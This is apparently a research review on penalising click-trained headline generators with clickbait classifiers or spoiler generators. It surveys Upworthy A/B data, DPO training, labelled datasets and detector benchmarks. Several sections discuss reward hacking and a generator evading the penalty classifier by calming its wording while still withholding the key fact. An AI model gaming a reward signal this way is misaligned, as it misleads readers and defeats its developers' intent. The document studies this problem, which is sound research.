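# Clickbait classifiers and spoiler generators as penalties on text generators trained for clicks

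## Clickbait, the curiosity gap and generators trained on clicks

Clickbait is a headline or social media post designed to attract clicks rather than inform the reader. *The Clickbait Challenge 2017* (Potthast and Hagen, 2018), a report on a competition for automatic clickbait detectors, defines it in nearly the same way. Its examples are exaggerated phrases such as "You won't believe ..." and needless omissions such as "This actor fell ...". It also points out that any post with a link baits clicks to some extent, so a yes-or-no label is a poor fit. The alternative is to ask several people how heavily a post relies on such techniques and average their answers into a clickbait strength from 0 (none) to 1 (heavy).

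Language models now write headlines, and a publisher can tune one on records of what readers clicked. A generator tuned this way tends toward clickbait. One remedy subtracts a penalty from the generator's reward whenever a second model classifies its headline as clickbait. However, the generator may learn to avoid the penalty while still leaving out the fact that readers click to find.

The usual explanation of why withholding information attracts clicks goes back to the economist George Loewenstein. His *The psychology of curiosity* (1994) treated curiosity as a "form of cognitively induced deprivation" that arises when people perceive a gap in what they know. On this view, curiosity is more like hunger than a love of learning. It is intense, passes quickly, goes along with impulsive behaviour and tends to disappoint once satisfied, much like clicking on a bad headline. *The Demand for,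 and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) later described curiosity as the desire to answer specific questions that capture attention. People don't feel deprived of everything they don't know, so a headline has to create a curiosity gap, the felt lack of one particular fact, by pointing to that fact and withholding it.

The fact that a clickbait post withholds is usually dull. Hagen, Fröbe and colleagues (2022) observe in *Clickbait Spoiling via Question Answering and Passage Retrieval* that it tends to be a phrase, a short passage or a list that could just as easily have gone in the post. The spoiler is the shortest text from the linked article that satisfies the reader's curiosity.

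### Loud wording and withheld facts

Clickbait has two ingredients, and either can occur without the other. Take an invented article about a food company, Tilbrook, that recalls its crunchy peanut butter because of salmonella. Here are four invented headlines for it:

| | States which product | Withholds which product |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | Tilbrook recalls its crunchy peanut butter over salmonella | Food company recalls a popular spread over salmonella |
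| Loud wording | SHOCKING salmonella nightmare as Tilbrook recalls its crunchy peanut butter | You won't BELIEVE which popular spread could poison your family |

The "SHOCKING" headline is irritating, but a reader with a jar in the cupboard can act on it without clicking. "Food company recalls a popular spread" could pass for sober news copy, yet the same reader has to click to learn which spread. Real posts also leave out the answer without exaggerating anything, as in a tweet that Potthast and Hagen reproduce: "Google is the second most powerful brand in the world. See who's first".

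Researchers who build headline generators already list withholding information separately from emotion and exaggeration. The prompts in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) offer "curiosity", which means withholding a key detail, and "emotion" as different strategies. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues, 2026) lists ten headline attributes, with separate entries for withholding essential facts and for exaggeration.

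Withholding and exaggeration are harder to separate in practice. Aperstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rewrite neutral headlines using one chosen tactic at a time. When told to withhold essential details from a headline about the White House budget chief expecting a delay in hitting the debt limit, the model returned "The White House budget chief reveals shocking delay in debt limit", which still reports the delay and only makes the tone more sensational. When told to exaggerate a headline about a lawsuit that calls a North Carolina law still harmful, it returned "You won't believe the impact of North Carolina's bathroom law", which leaves out the claim that the law is still harmful. In both published examples, the model produced something close to the other tactic.

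### Does withholding more win more clicks?

Psychology suggests that curiosity should peak when people know some of the answer, because those who know all of it have nothing to be curious about and those who know almost none of it may not care. Click training may therefore not push a generator toward saying as little as possible. *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* offers some recent support from two preregistered experiments, in which people chose whether to read or skip the chapters of an article. Participants who learned that they had got about a third of a chapter's pretest questions right were more likely to read on than those who weren't told how they had done.

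The best evidence on headlines comes from Upworthy, an American publisher that became famous for this style. In *The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the records of its headline tests from January 2013 to April 2015. The records cover 32,487 experiments, with about 538 million assignments of viewers to headlines. Editors wrote several "packages" of headline and image for an article, and the website showed each visitor one at random and counted how many visitors clicked.

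Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, used this archive to explain why earlier findings conflicted. Of nine published results comparing curiosity headlines with plain summaries, curiosity headlines did worse in three, did better in two, and had no detectable effect in four. Most of those experiments had sorted headlines into two categories. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias suspected that the effect of adding information to a headline depends on how much it already contains, and they registered their hypotheses before running the confirmatory analysis.

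They needed a continuous measure and chose concreteness, which is roughly how easily a person can picture what the words refer to. An existing dictionary rates "tomato" at 5, "sound" at 3.7 and "idea" at 1.62. Their program looks up each word in a headline, gives named people, places and organisations a 5, drops most filler words and takes the average. To check it, they had 176 people rate 320 headlines. The average human ratings correlated with the computed scores at 0.61, which is decent for such a crude method.

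They then compared headlines only within a test and only where the image was the same, which left 8,977 tests and 35,910 headlines. Their statistical model lets the effect of a headline's concreteness vary with the average concreteness of all the headlines in its test. With their fitted coefficients, the effect on the log-odds of a click is

effect of concreteness = 0.168 − 0.058 × (average concreteness of the test)

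where one unit of headline concreteness is two standard deviations. The effect starts out positive, reaches zero near an average of 2.9 and is negative beyond that. Allowing for uncertainty, more concrete headlines won significantly more clicks in tests averaging below 2.58 and significantly fewer in tests averaging above 3.06. At the vaguest end of the scale, the model predicts a click rate of 0.91% for a more concrete headline and 0.86% for a less concrete one. At the most concrete end the order flips, with 1.06% for the more concrete headline and 1.17% for the vaguer one.

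So a curiosity gap can backfire, but only 8.7% of the tests fell in the range where being more concrete helped, against 50.9% in the range where it hurt. Training a generator on these data would therefore reward vagueness much more often than penalize it. The reward would have a limit, because a headline that gives readers nothing to be curious about also loses.

This evidence has limits. Upworthy's visitors had chosen a site known for such headlines, as Aubin Le Quéré and Matias acknowledge, and Scacco and Muddiman's *The curiosity effect* (2019) reports a field test in which readers of nine local newspaper sites favoured summary headlines. Random assignment shows that one headline beat another, but not that concreteness was the reason, since a writer who makes a headline vaguer usually changes other things as well. Concreteness is also only a rough proxy for withholding. The tweet about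 powerful brands names Google, a word with the maximum concreteness score, but still omits the fact the reader wants.

### From clicks to a training signal

The first step in training on clicks is the A/B test just described. Sudhir (2026), in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, a talk on tuning language models with Upworthy data, gives a typical pair of headlines about the death penalty, both for the same article. One got 19 clicks from 3,017 impressions (0.63%) and the other 26 from 2,974 (0.87%), which Sudhir presents as a 38% higher click rate from framing alone. But the difference is only seven clicks. If the headlines were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 27% of the time, according to a standard two-proportion test. Because single pairs are this noisy, click data become informative when many pairs are combined.

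Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) report in *Author Correction* that a caching fault probably disturbed random assignment in up to 7,004 of the archive's tests (22%) between June 2013 and January 2014. Matias (2024) adds that teams with published causal findings repeated their analyses without the suspect tests and found no material differences.

The second step is often to train a click predictor, a model that takes a headline and returns a score for how well it will draw clicks. A simple recipe takes a winner and a loser from the same test and adjusts the model to reduce

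loss = −log σ(score of winner − score of loser)

where σ is the function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the winner's score pulls ahead. Comparing within a test matters because some articles draw clicks under any headline, and the predictor shouldn't credit the headline for the article.

Such predictors can be pretty good. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, tested an 8-billion-parameter model on 2,892 Upworthy pairs from a later period than its training data, keeping only pairs with a statistically significant winner. When they asked the model which headline it would click, it was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. After they tuned it on the share of clicks each headline received, it was right 86.5% of the time. The untuned model also favoured headlines phrased as questions, which got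 fewer clicks. Click training therefore teaches a model what this audience responded to, which differs from the popular stereotype of clickbait.

The third step tunes the generator, commonly in one of two ways. One is reinforcement learning, in which the generator writes a headline, the click predictor scores it, and an update to the generator's weights makes high-scoring headlines more probable. Because the predictor is only a model, the generator may find text that scores well for bad reasons. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) had this problem early, in *Clickbait?*, where they used a learned "sensationalism" score as the reward. Maximising it gave unnatural phrases, so they had to balance the reward against ordinary training on existing headlines.

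The other route, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the predictor and trains on the pairs themselves. For a winning headline w and a losing headline l on the same article, it reduces

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l)) ] )

Here p is a headline's probability under the model in training, and p₀ is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model. The first ratio measures how much training has raised the winner's probability, and the second does the same for the loser. Training pushes the first ratio above the second, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. The loss has no term for whether the headline is informative. Sudhir reports that plain DPO on the Upworthy tests multiplied the number of clickbait phrases by 10 to 25, and calls this reward hacking, meaning that a model does well on its training target in a way its developers didn't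 want.

### The penalty, and what counts as evasion

The remedy changes the target. In its simplest form,

total = click score − λ × clickbait score

where λ, the penalty weight, sets how much a unit of clickbait costs. At λ = 0 this is plain click training. If λ is very large, the clicks stop mattering and the generator settles on whatever the penalising model scores lowest.

Either a clickbait classifier or a spoiler generator can supply the clickbait score. A classifier usually takes the headline's text and rates how strong the clickbait is. It can detect some withholding from phrases like "see who's first", but a model that gets only the headline can't directly detect that a fact is missing, because the fact is in the article. A spoiler generator takes both the headline and the article and returns the fact the headline leaves out, so a penalty can depend on whether there was anything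 left to reveal.

The peanut butter headlines show how much the choice matters. The scores below are invented, and λ is 0.5 in both totals. The spoiler penalty is idealised as 1 if the headline withholds the product and 0 if it doesn't.

| Headline | Click score | Classifier score | Total with classifier | Spoiler penalty | Total with spoiler penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, states the product | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.50 |
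| Loud, states the product | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Plain, withholds the product | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Loud, withholds the product | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.30 |

Without a penalty, "You won't BELIEVE which popular spread" wins. With the classifier penalty, the winner is "Food company recalls a popular spread over salmonella", which drops the sensational style but still withholds the product's name. With the spoiler penalty, the "SHOCKING" headline that names the product wins. Raising λ above 2 makes the informative plain headline win under the classifier penalty, but only because the classifier's scores for the two plain headlines differ slightly in this example. If the scores were the same, no value of λ would make the informative one win.

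Evasion is a drop in the penalising classifier's score that independent judges of clickbait don't confirm. The judges might be human raters, or a detector that was trained on different data and not used to train the generator. In the example, the classifier's score drops from 0.95 to 0.20 when the generator switches from the loud withholding headline to the plain one. If human raters score the plain one at 0.80, most of that drop is evasion. If they also score it at 0.20, the generator hasn't evaded the classifier in this sense, because the wording did get calmer, although the reader still doesn't know which jar to throw out.

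The judges' agreement is therefore not enough to show real improvement. Someone who sees only the headline should be able to say which product the company recalled, and the answer should match the article, since a headline that names the wrong brand also closes the curiosity gap. The generator should also score higher on clicks than it did before click training. Otherwise the penalty has just undone the training, and the publisher could have kept the original model.

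## Choosing the labelled data that tell a classifier what clickbait is

A clickbait classifier learns from labelled texts, so the choice of those texts determines what the generator is penalised for. If the raters mostly objected to shouting, the generator will learn to stop shouting but may have no reason to stop withholding facts. The definitions of clickbait in public datasets differ a lot, and some barely overlap.

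### The Webis Clickbait Corpus 2017

The standard dataset is the one used in the 2017 detector competition, which Potthast, Gollub and colleagues (2018) describe in *Crowdsourcing a Large Corpus of Clickbait on Twitter*. They ranked English-language news publishers by retweets and meant to take the top 30, but got three Twitter handles wrong and ended up with 27, including the New York Times, BuzzFeed and Breitbart. From December 2016 to April 2017 they collected 459,541 tweets, each with exactly one link and no video, and archived the linked articles. They then sampled at most ten tweets per publisher per day, which left 38,517. Webis, the research group that hosts the corpus, gives a slightly wider period on its download page, November 2016 to June 2017.

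Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, rated each tweet as "not", "slightly", "considerably" or "heavily" clickbaiting. These grades count as 0, 0.33, 0.66 and 1, and their average is the tweet's clickbait strength. Workers earned one cent per tweet. According to the slides *Clickbait Challenge 2017* by Gollub, Potthast and colleagues (2017), each task held ten new tweets plus two check tweets from an earlier corpus, which helped expose careless workers. The team reviewed more than 600,000 ratings and rejected 35.9% of the work. The majority of raters considered 9,276 tweets, or 24%, to be clickbait.

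The team chose four grades after a pilot on the 2,992 tweets of its previous corpus, with ten ratings for each tweet. On a yes-or-no scale, an average of 85% of raters agreed with the majority. This fell to 63% on the four-grade scale, but rose to 84% when the team merged the two lower grades and the two upper ones. The finer scale therefore barely reduced agreement on whether a tweet was clickbait, and its grades can still be merged into two classes. A penalty can use the extra detail, because a headline that goes from "heavily" to "slightly" clickbaiting should get some credit for it.

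That previous corpus, the Webis Clickbait Corpus 2016, is a weaker basis for a classifier. According to Webis, it contains tweets from the 20 most retweeted publishers, each labelled as clickbait or not by three annotators, and 767 of the tweets got a clickbait label from at least two of the three. All the tweets come from a single week, so a classifier could easily confuse that week's news topics with clickbait.

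### What low agreement means for a penalty

The raters of the 2017 corpus didn't agree much. The usual measure is Fleiss' κ, which discounts the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement measure κ is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. Potthast and colleagues report a κ of 0.21 for the four grades and 0.36 for two classes. If, for example, a quarter of all ratings were "clickbait", two raters labelling at random in that proportion would agree on 62.5% of tweets, while a κ of 0.36 would mean that the real raters agree on 76%.

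The figure of 0.21 somewhat understates how well the raters agree, because Fleiss' κ ignores the order of the grades, so "not" against "slightly" counts as much as "not" against "heavily". Averaging the ratings also makes the labels more reliable. If one rater's two-class label has a reliability of 0.36, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of five raters a reliability of about 0.74. Random errors in single labels will also have little effect on a classifier trained on thousands of tweets.

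Smoothing doesn't help if the raters have different things in mind. *A Two-Level Classification Approach for Detecting Clickbait Posts using Text-Based Features* (2017) prints some tweets from the corpus with their individual ratings. One reads "Donald Trump's biggest fan is worried he won't follow through on immigration 'promises'". The linked article's headline names the fan, Ann Coulter, but the tweet doesn't. Two raters gave this tweet 0, one gave it 0.33 and two gave it 1. The average is 0.47, but only one of the five raters chose a score between the extremes. Some raters may have noticed the calm wording, and others the missing name.

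Suppose three in five raters call a headline clickbait when its wording is loud, and the other two do so when it withholds facts. A classifier that correctly predicts their average rating gives 1 to a headline that is loud and withholds facts, and 0.4 to one that only withholds facts. A generator can then cut its penalty by 60% by toning down its wording while still withholding facts, without exploiting any flaw in the classifier.

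Potthast and colleagues gave the workers who labelled their tweets everyday definitions of clickbait from Facebook, Wikipedia and HuffPoSpoilers (an account that gave away the answers to HuffPost headlines), along with two examples of clickbait and two of ordinary tweets. The instructions also warned workers not to confuse gossip with clickbait. The team think that clickbait withholds crucial information and can also be emotional, sensational or condescending, but they didn't regard any of these properties as strictly necessary and settled for whatever readers perceive as bait. In one pilot, workers marked the words behind each judgment. This could have shown what they were reacting to, but it took much longer and didn't improve agreement, so the team dropped it.

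### Headline datasets sorted by publisher

Other datasets have far better agreement because of how their headlines were chosen, which should worry anyone who builds a penalty on them. For *Stop Clickbait*, Chakraborty, Paranjape and colleagues (2016) took their clickbait from five sites known for it, including BuzzFeed, Upworthy and ViralNova. Six volunteers checked 8,069 of the sites' headlines, with at least three volunteers per headline, and a majority called 7,623 of them clickbait, with a κ of 0.79. The ordinary headlines came from Wikinews, a news site that volunteers write under a strict style guide. Chakraborty and colleagues treated these as a gold standard because of Wikinews's own checks, and they don't describe labelling them. The final dataset has 7,500 headlines of each kind.

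So every ordinary headline comes from one site and every clickbait headline from a handful of others, and a classifier can score well by telling the sites apart. The differences are large:

| | Clickbait sites | Wikinews |
|---|---|---|
| Average headline length | 10 words | 7 words |
| Average word length | 4.5 characters | 6 characters |
| Headlines with contractions such as "you're" | about 22% | 0.6% |
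| Share of words that are stop words ("the", "of") | 45% | 18% |

With equal numbers of clickbait and non-clickbait headlines, if a rule flagged every headline with a contraction, about 97% of the headlines it flagged would be clickbait. Contractions have nothing to do with whether a headline withholds a fact. The table shows that a classifier could do well while learning very little about clickbait, though it doesn't prove that any particular classifier relies on such cues.

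Rony, Hassan and Yousuf (2017), in *Diving Deep into Clickbaits*, used a larger version with 32,000 headlines, which adds the New York Times, the Guardian and The Hindu. Their best classifier reached an accuracy of 98.3%. They write that at least three volunteers labelled every headline, but the earlier description says that only headlines from the clickbait sites went to volunteers. Potthast and colleagues put a question mark beside the agreement figure for this version. They suspect that reviewers of such datasets saw the headlines unshuffled or with their sources showing. They also quote the maker of a smaller dataset from Reddit, who attributed his κ of 0.84 to the headlines already being sorted into "well defined categories" when he collected them.

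Rony and colleagues then ran their classifier on 1.67 million Facebook posts. It flagged 62% of posts from entertainment and lifestyle broadcasters such as HGTV and E!, but only 46% of posts from outlets they had listed as clickbait publishers. The broadcasters may really post more clickbait, but a classifier that reacts to a chatty style would give the same result, and these posts have no human labels to show which explanation is right.

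A generator could easily avoid such a penalty by writing like Wikinews, with short headlines full of nouns and free of contractions. "Food company recalls a popular spread over salmonella" fits that style. The 2017 Webis corpus has much less of this problem because each publisher's tweets can be labelled as clickbait or not. BuzzFeed and Breitbart tweet more clickbait than the others, but they account for only a modest part of the total.

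### A definition that rests on withheld information

Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto (2025), in *Te Ahorré Un Click* (Spanish for "saved you a click"), argue that researchers have confused clickbait with related concepts such as sensationalism and broken promises. In their view, the curiosity gap is what makes something clickbait. They define clickbait as a technique for writing headlines and teasers that deliberately leave out information to raise curiosity and get clicks. Since nobody can see a writer's intentions, their rule is to label a teaser as clickbait if it omits information that isn't obvious from context and thereby entices the reader to click.

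It is hard to judge what is "obvious from context", and they illustrate this with two tweets from the pandemic. The first, from June 2020, reported that a golfer had tested positive during a PGA Tour tournament. They label it as ordinary news because it was the tournament's first case, so the case itself was the story. The second, from that November, reported that a Real Madrid player had tested positive before a match against Inter. They label it as clickbait because matches by then went ahead regardless, so the story was which player would miss the game. The tweets are worded almost identically, so a rater has to know the date and the audience to tell them apart.

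Other rules follow from the definition. A lurid headline about a celebrity calling her boyfriend a "thief" isn't clickbait, because it leaves no information out. A question isn't clickbait if the same tweet answers it. Exaggeration can still count when it creates an information gap, as when a headline describes a space hurricane as "spectacular" without saying what is spectacular about it.

The dataset contains 3,500 tweets from 18 large news outlets across the Spanish-speaking world, collected between October 2020 and October 2021, along with the text of the linked articles. Three people labelled every tweet and reached a κ of 0.825. This is much higher than 0.36, but two of the three had also written the paper, and the group discussed its disagreements on an initial sample of 100. The result shows that a few people who know the rules well can apply them consistently, but not that ordinary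 readers would agree with them about what counts as clickbait.

Even with this definition, the data contain surface cues. In the test set, 93% of the texts with a question mark were clickbait, though they made up only 26% of the clickbait. A penalty trained on these data might therefore first teach a generator to avoid question marks. Mordecki and colleagues also gave their classifiers only the tweet and the headline, without the date or the article, so nothing in the input distinguished the golfer from the footballer. GPT-4 found only a quarter of the clickbait when they asked it whether each headline was clickbait. But the prompt didn't include their definition, so this may partly reflect a different understanding of the word.

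### Labels for individual tactics

A dataset that labelled withholding and exaggeration separately would let a developer weight the penalty for each differently. Nofar, Portal and colleagues (2025) tried to build one in *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution*. They list ten tactics, among them "curiosity gap", "exaggeration and hyperbole", "ambiguous references" and "unfinished narratives". They had GPT-4o rewrite real news headlines using one or more of them, and labelled each rewrite with the tactics named in the prompt.

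The weakness is that the labels record what GPT-4o was supposed to do, which may differ from what it did. In one published example, the original headline is "Meta AI spending plans cause share price slump", and the "curiosity gap" version is "Why Did Meta's Huge AI Bet Send Its Stock Tumbling Overnight?" The rewrite still gives the company, the cause and the fall in the share price, and mainly adds a question and some drama. The rewriting experiment by Aperstein and colleagues had the same mix-up of tactics, and a classifier trained on such labels would inherit it.

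The Wikinews problem recurs here in a new form, because people wrote all the ordinary headlines and GPT-4o wrote all the clickbait. A fine-tuned BERT model (a small language model often used for classification) got an F1 score of 0.91, where F1 combines the share of flagged headlines that are clickbait with the share of clickbait that gets flagged. Some of that score could come from recognising GPT-4o's style. A penalty based on such a classifier could then fall on a language model's good headlines, since those are machine-written too.

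GPT-4o and Gemini scored only 0.40 to 0.47 as detectors, but the comparison with BERT looks unreliable. If all the published figures refer to the clickbait class, they imply that about half of the headlines used to test BERT were clickbait, compared with 11% to 16% of those used to test GPT-4o and Gemini.

### Three headlines under each definition

The headlines below are again about the peanut butter recall, in a case where nobody has fallen ill. The first is loud, the second withholds the product, and the third is false. The entries are interpretations of the published definitions, since nobody has labelled these headlines. Two of the definitions have not been introduced yet. *8 Amazing Secrets for Getting More Clicks* (Biyani, Tsioutsiouliklis and Blackmer, 2016) defines clickbait as articles whose misleading titles exaggerate what is on the page. *NoticIA* (2024), another Spanish dataset,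 covers headlines that arouse curiosity with a question or with a claim that is incomplete, sensationalist, exaggerated or misleading.

| Definition | SHOCKING salmonella nightmare as Tilbrook recalls its crunchy peanut butter | Food company recalls a popular spread over salmonella | Tilbrook's crunchy peanut butter puts three in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mordecki and colleagues (withheld information) | No | Yes | No |
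| Biyani and colleagues (deception) | Probably | No | Yes |
| *NoticIA* (any of these) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Potthast and colleagues (perceived as bait) | Fairly high | Raters probably split | Low, unless raters open the article |
| Chakraborty and colleagues (in effect, style of the source) | Unclear | No | No |
| Nofar and colleagues (tactic) | Sensationalism | Curiosity gap or ambiguous reference | None of the ten |

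The false headline does well under most of these. Rony and colleagues mention failure to deliver on promises in their definition, but they trained their classifier on labelled headlines alone, and nobody can tell from a headline whether the article delivers. *Fishing for Clickbaits in Social Images and Texts* (Glenski, Arendt and colleagues, 2017) gives a real case from the Webis data. A tweet asks whether scientists could recreate a prehistoric beast from preserved dinosaur cells, and the headline of the linked article says they still can't.

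Finished detectors also produce conflicting results. In *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks*, Molina, Sundar and colleagues (2021) ran four of them on the same headlines, and all four results matched only 47% of the time. According to Penn State's *Clickbait headlines might not lure readers much, may confuse AI*, the results matched on 175 headlines, 139 of which the detectors classed as clickbait. No headline phrased as a question was classed as non-clickbait by all four.

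### Old phrases, missing images and Spanish

All the English datasets labelled by people are about a decade old. Chakraborty and colleagues collected their clickbait in September 2015, when "Will Blow Your Mind" was still a common phrase, and they compiled a list of such phrases for their classifier. Data this old suit a generator trained on Upworthy's tests, which are about the same age, but they are a problem for one trained on a newsroom's current clicks, because the classifier may give low scores to newer bait phrases that no rater saw.

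Tweets also differ from headlines in that many include images. Glenski and colleagues found images in 47% of the labelled Webis tweets they examined, and raters had instructions to pay special attention to them. Potthast and Hagen show a tweet whose image reveals what its text withholds, and people rated it as fairly mild clickbait. A classifier that reads only the text of such a tweet learns that the withholding phrase is harmless. A developer who wants to score plain headlines could train only on tweets without images, but would lose nearly half the data.

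The Spanish dataset has the best definition of clickbait for this purpose, but its language is the most obvious obstacle to using it. A developer could fine-tune a multilingual model on it and hope that the distinction carries over to English, but Mordecki and colleagues tested only Spanish. It might be safer to apply their labelling rules to a few thousand of the English Webis tweets, whose archived articles and dates provide the context that the rules need.

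### Matching the data to the penalty

The 2017 Webis corpus is the best starting point for a classifier that scores headlines on their own. It is large, its labels are graded, and its two classes don't come from different publishers. A penalty based on it will mostly measure how much a headline seems like clickbait to American readers of the Twitter era, and will mix loud wording and withheld facts in unknown proportions. That may be enough for someone who only wants to get rid of phrases like "You won't BELIEVE".

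A penalty on withheld information needs labels like those of Mordecki and colleagues, and preferably a model that also reads the article. The Webis Clickbait Spoiling Corpus 2022, which pairs clickbait posts with the facts they withhold, is better suited to that. None of the datasets here has reliable labels for deception, but both Webis corpora include the articles a fact-checking model would need. The headline datasets from 2016 and 2017 are the riskiest basis for a penalty, even though classifiers reach high accuracy on them.

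The choice of labelled data also limits which detectors can check the result. If the generator has learned to evade the classifier, the classifier's score drops but an independent detector doesn't confirm the drop. Two detectors trained on the datasets of Chakraborty and Rony wouldn't be independent, since one dataset is an enlarged version of the other. The two Webis corpora are also closely related, because the same team used the 2016 tweets to design the 2017 task and to check its workers. If the penalty comes from Webis labels, a detector built on the Spanish rules would be a better check, because it could flag a calm headline that still withholds the product's name.

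## Testing a clickbait classifier before using it as a penalty

The usual way to test a clickbait classifier is to compare its scores with human labels on texts it didn't see in training. This is a sensible start, but a classifier can do well on this test and still work poorly as a penalty.

### The Clickbait Challenge 2017

The best-known test of this kind is the 2017 competition on the Webis tweets, each with a clickbait strength score averaged over five raters. A hundred teams registered, but only 13 submitted a working detector. According to Potthast and Hagen, the organisers released 19,538 labelled tweets for training and kept 18,979 for the test. Teams uploaded software instead of predictions, so they never had access to the test tweets.

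Each detector had to predict a tweet's clickbait strength, and the main measure was the mean squared error:

MSE = average of (predicted strength − human strength)²

Always guessing the mean strength gives a mean squared error of 0.0735. The winning detector, zingel, got 0.033, a bit less than half of that. The square root of 0.033 is 0.18, about half the distance between two neighbouring grades. Some of the remaining error comes from the labels, because five other raters would have given a slightly different average.

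Potthast and Hagen also sorted the tweets into two classes and computed accuracy, precision (the share of flagged tweets that really are clickbait), recall (the share of all clickbait that the detector flags) and F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Zingel's precision was 0.719 and its recall 0.650, which gives an F1 of 0.683. Its accuracy was 85.6%, but a detector that never flags anything would be right about 76% of the time, because about that share of the tweets weren't clickbait. One entry reached 76.4% accuracy while finding only 1.2% of the clickbait.

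Another entry, torpedo, had an F1 of 0.650, close to the winner's, but its mean squared error of 0.079 was worse than always guessing the mean. This can happen when a detector ranks tweets roughly correctly but scores them too high or too low. Such a detector may work as a filter, but its scores would need correcting before anyone multiplied them by a penalty weight.

Zingel's design is simple by today's standards. Zhou (2017), in *Clickbait Detection in Tweets Using Self-attentive Network*, describes a small neural network that reads only the tweet's text. It turns each word into a list of 100 numbers and reads the list of words forwards and backwards, so that the representation of each word takes in its context. It then gives every word a weight, takes the weighted average, and computes from it how likely a rater is to choose each of the four grades. The predicted strength is

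strength = 0 × p₁ + ⅓ × p₂ + ⅔ × p₃ + 1 × p₄

where p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities of the four grades, from "not" to "heavily" clickbaiting. Zhou trained five such networks and averaged their predictions.

Predicting the probability of each of the four grades could help with a penalty, because accurate predictions would show when raters were split. *Identifying Clickbait Posts on Social Media with an Ensemble of Linear Models* (Grigorev, 2017) mentions a tweet about an iPhone storage feature that three raters graded 0, one 0.33 and one 0.66. The correct probabilities are therefore 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and the strength is 0.2. For the tweet that withheld Ann Coulter's name, the correct probabilities are 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0.4. The competition scored only the average, so zingel's result doesn't show how well it predicts such splits.

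### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Most recent detectors use much larger pretrained language models. A developer can fine-tune a model such as BERT on labelled headlines, or prompt a general model such as GPT-4o to classify a headline as clickbait or not, perhaps with a few examples.

In *Click It or Leave It*, Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues (2026) used an OpenAI model to turn each headline into 1,000 numbers that represent its meaning. They added 15 hand-made "informativeness measures", such as the share of capital letters, the number of superlatives and how easy the text is to read. A set of decision trees then classified the headline using both. On a test set with equal numbers of clickbait and ordinary headlines, this hybrid got an F1 of 0.909, compared with 0.864 for the OpenAI numbers alone and 0.821 for the hand-made measures alone. Gemini 3 Flash got 0.84 when the prompt included examples.

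Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Acting Flatterers via LLMs Sycophancy*, detect clickbait using language models' tendency to agree with the user. GPT-4o first rates a headline's credibility from 0 to 100. It then writes one argument meant to raise the rating and another meant to lower it, and rewrites them if the rating doesn't move far enough. Three BERT models process the headline and the two arguments, and a final layer decides whether the headline is clickbait. This method had the highest accuracy on all three datasets they tried, but it needs several GPT-4o requests per headline. That would be expensive during training, when a generator may write millions of headlines.

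*What Makes You CLIC* (Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of 2,907 Croatian headlines from 2000 to 2024. About half are clickbait, so labelling every headline as clickbait would give an F1 of about 0.7. A fine-tuned model for South Slavic languages got 0.78. GPT-4.1 ranged from 0.30 to 0.68 with English prompts. It got 0.60 when asked only to classify the headline, and 0.30 when the prompt added a definition of clickbait and a list of its features. Anyone who uses a prompted model as a penalty should therefore test the exact prompt.

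| Test | Best detector | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Potthast and Hagen: 18,979 tweets, about 24% clickbait | Zingel: F1 0.683 | Not tested |
| Michaluk and colleagues: about 4,000 pooled texts, half clickbait | Hybrid: F1 0.909 | Gemini 3 Flash: F1 0.84 |
| Zhang and colleagues: three sets of 717, 600 and 200 headlines | Opposing arguments: accuracy 94.5%, 87.5%, 73.8% | GPT-4o with examples: accuracy 89.1%, 85.8%, 65.5% |
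| Anđelić and colleagues: about 290 Croatian headlines | Fine-tuned model: F1 0.78 | GPT-4.1: F1 0.30 to 0.68 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, and only if they refer to the same dataset. The difference between 0.683 in 2017 and 0.909 in 2026 therefore doesn't show that detection improved, partly because the share of clickbait in the test affects the score. Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues (2026) report in *ClickGuard*, a follow-up that puts the hybrid into a browser extension, that it missed 208 of 1,993 clickbait headlines and wrongly flagged 150 of 2,007 ordinary ones. If it made errors at the same rates on data with 24% clickbait, its precision would fall from 0.92 to 0.79 and its F1 from 0.91 to 0.84.

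The remaining difference from 0.683 could come from better methods or easier data. The pooled data include a headline collection whose clickbait comes from sites such as BuzzFeed and Upworthy, so the hybrid can gain accuracy by recognising a publisher's style. Michaluk and colleagues also give conflicting descriptions of whether they used the tweets in the 2017 corpus or the headlines of the linked articles. Raters judged the tweets, so if the study used the headlines, some labels describe text that no rater saw.

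Zhang and colleagues' results depend heavily on the dataset. Their method scores about 21 percentage points lower on the hardest dataset than on the easiest, while its lead over the best rival is never more than three points. On the hardest dataset, that lead is five or six headlines. They also report an F1 of 95.8% for clickbait on the 717 headlines, which can't be right. With 244 clickbait headlines and an accuracy of 94.45%, F1 could be at most about 92.5%. The published figure fits the ordinary headlines instead, which would put the F1 for clickbait at about 91.7%.

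GPT-4o, given examples in its prompt, beat fine-tuned BERT on all three of Zhang and colleagues' datasets. Stronger general models have come out since, so this result is weak evidence of how well the best current ones would do.

### Why a good test score isn't enough

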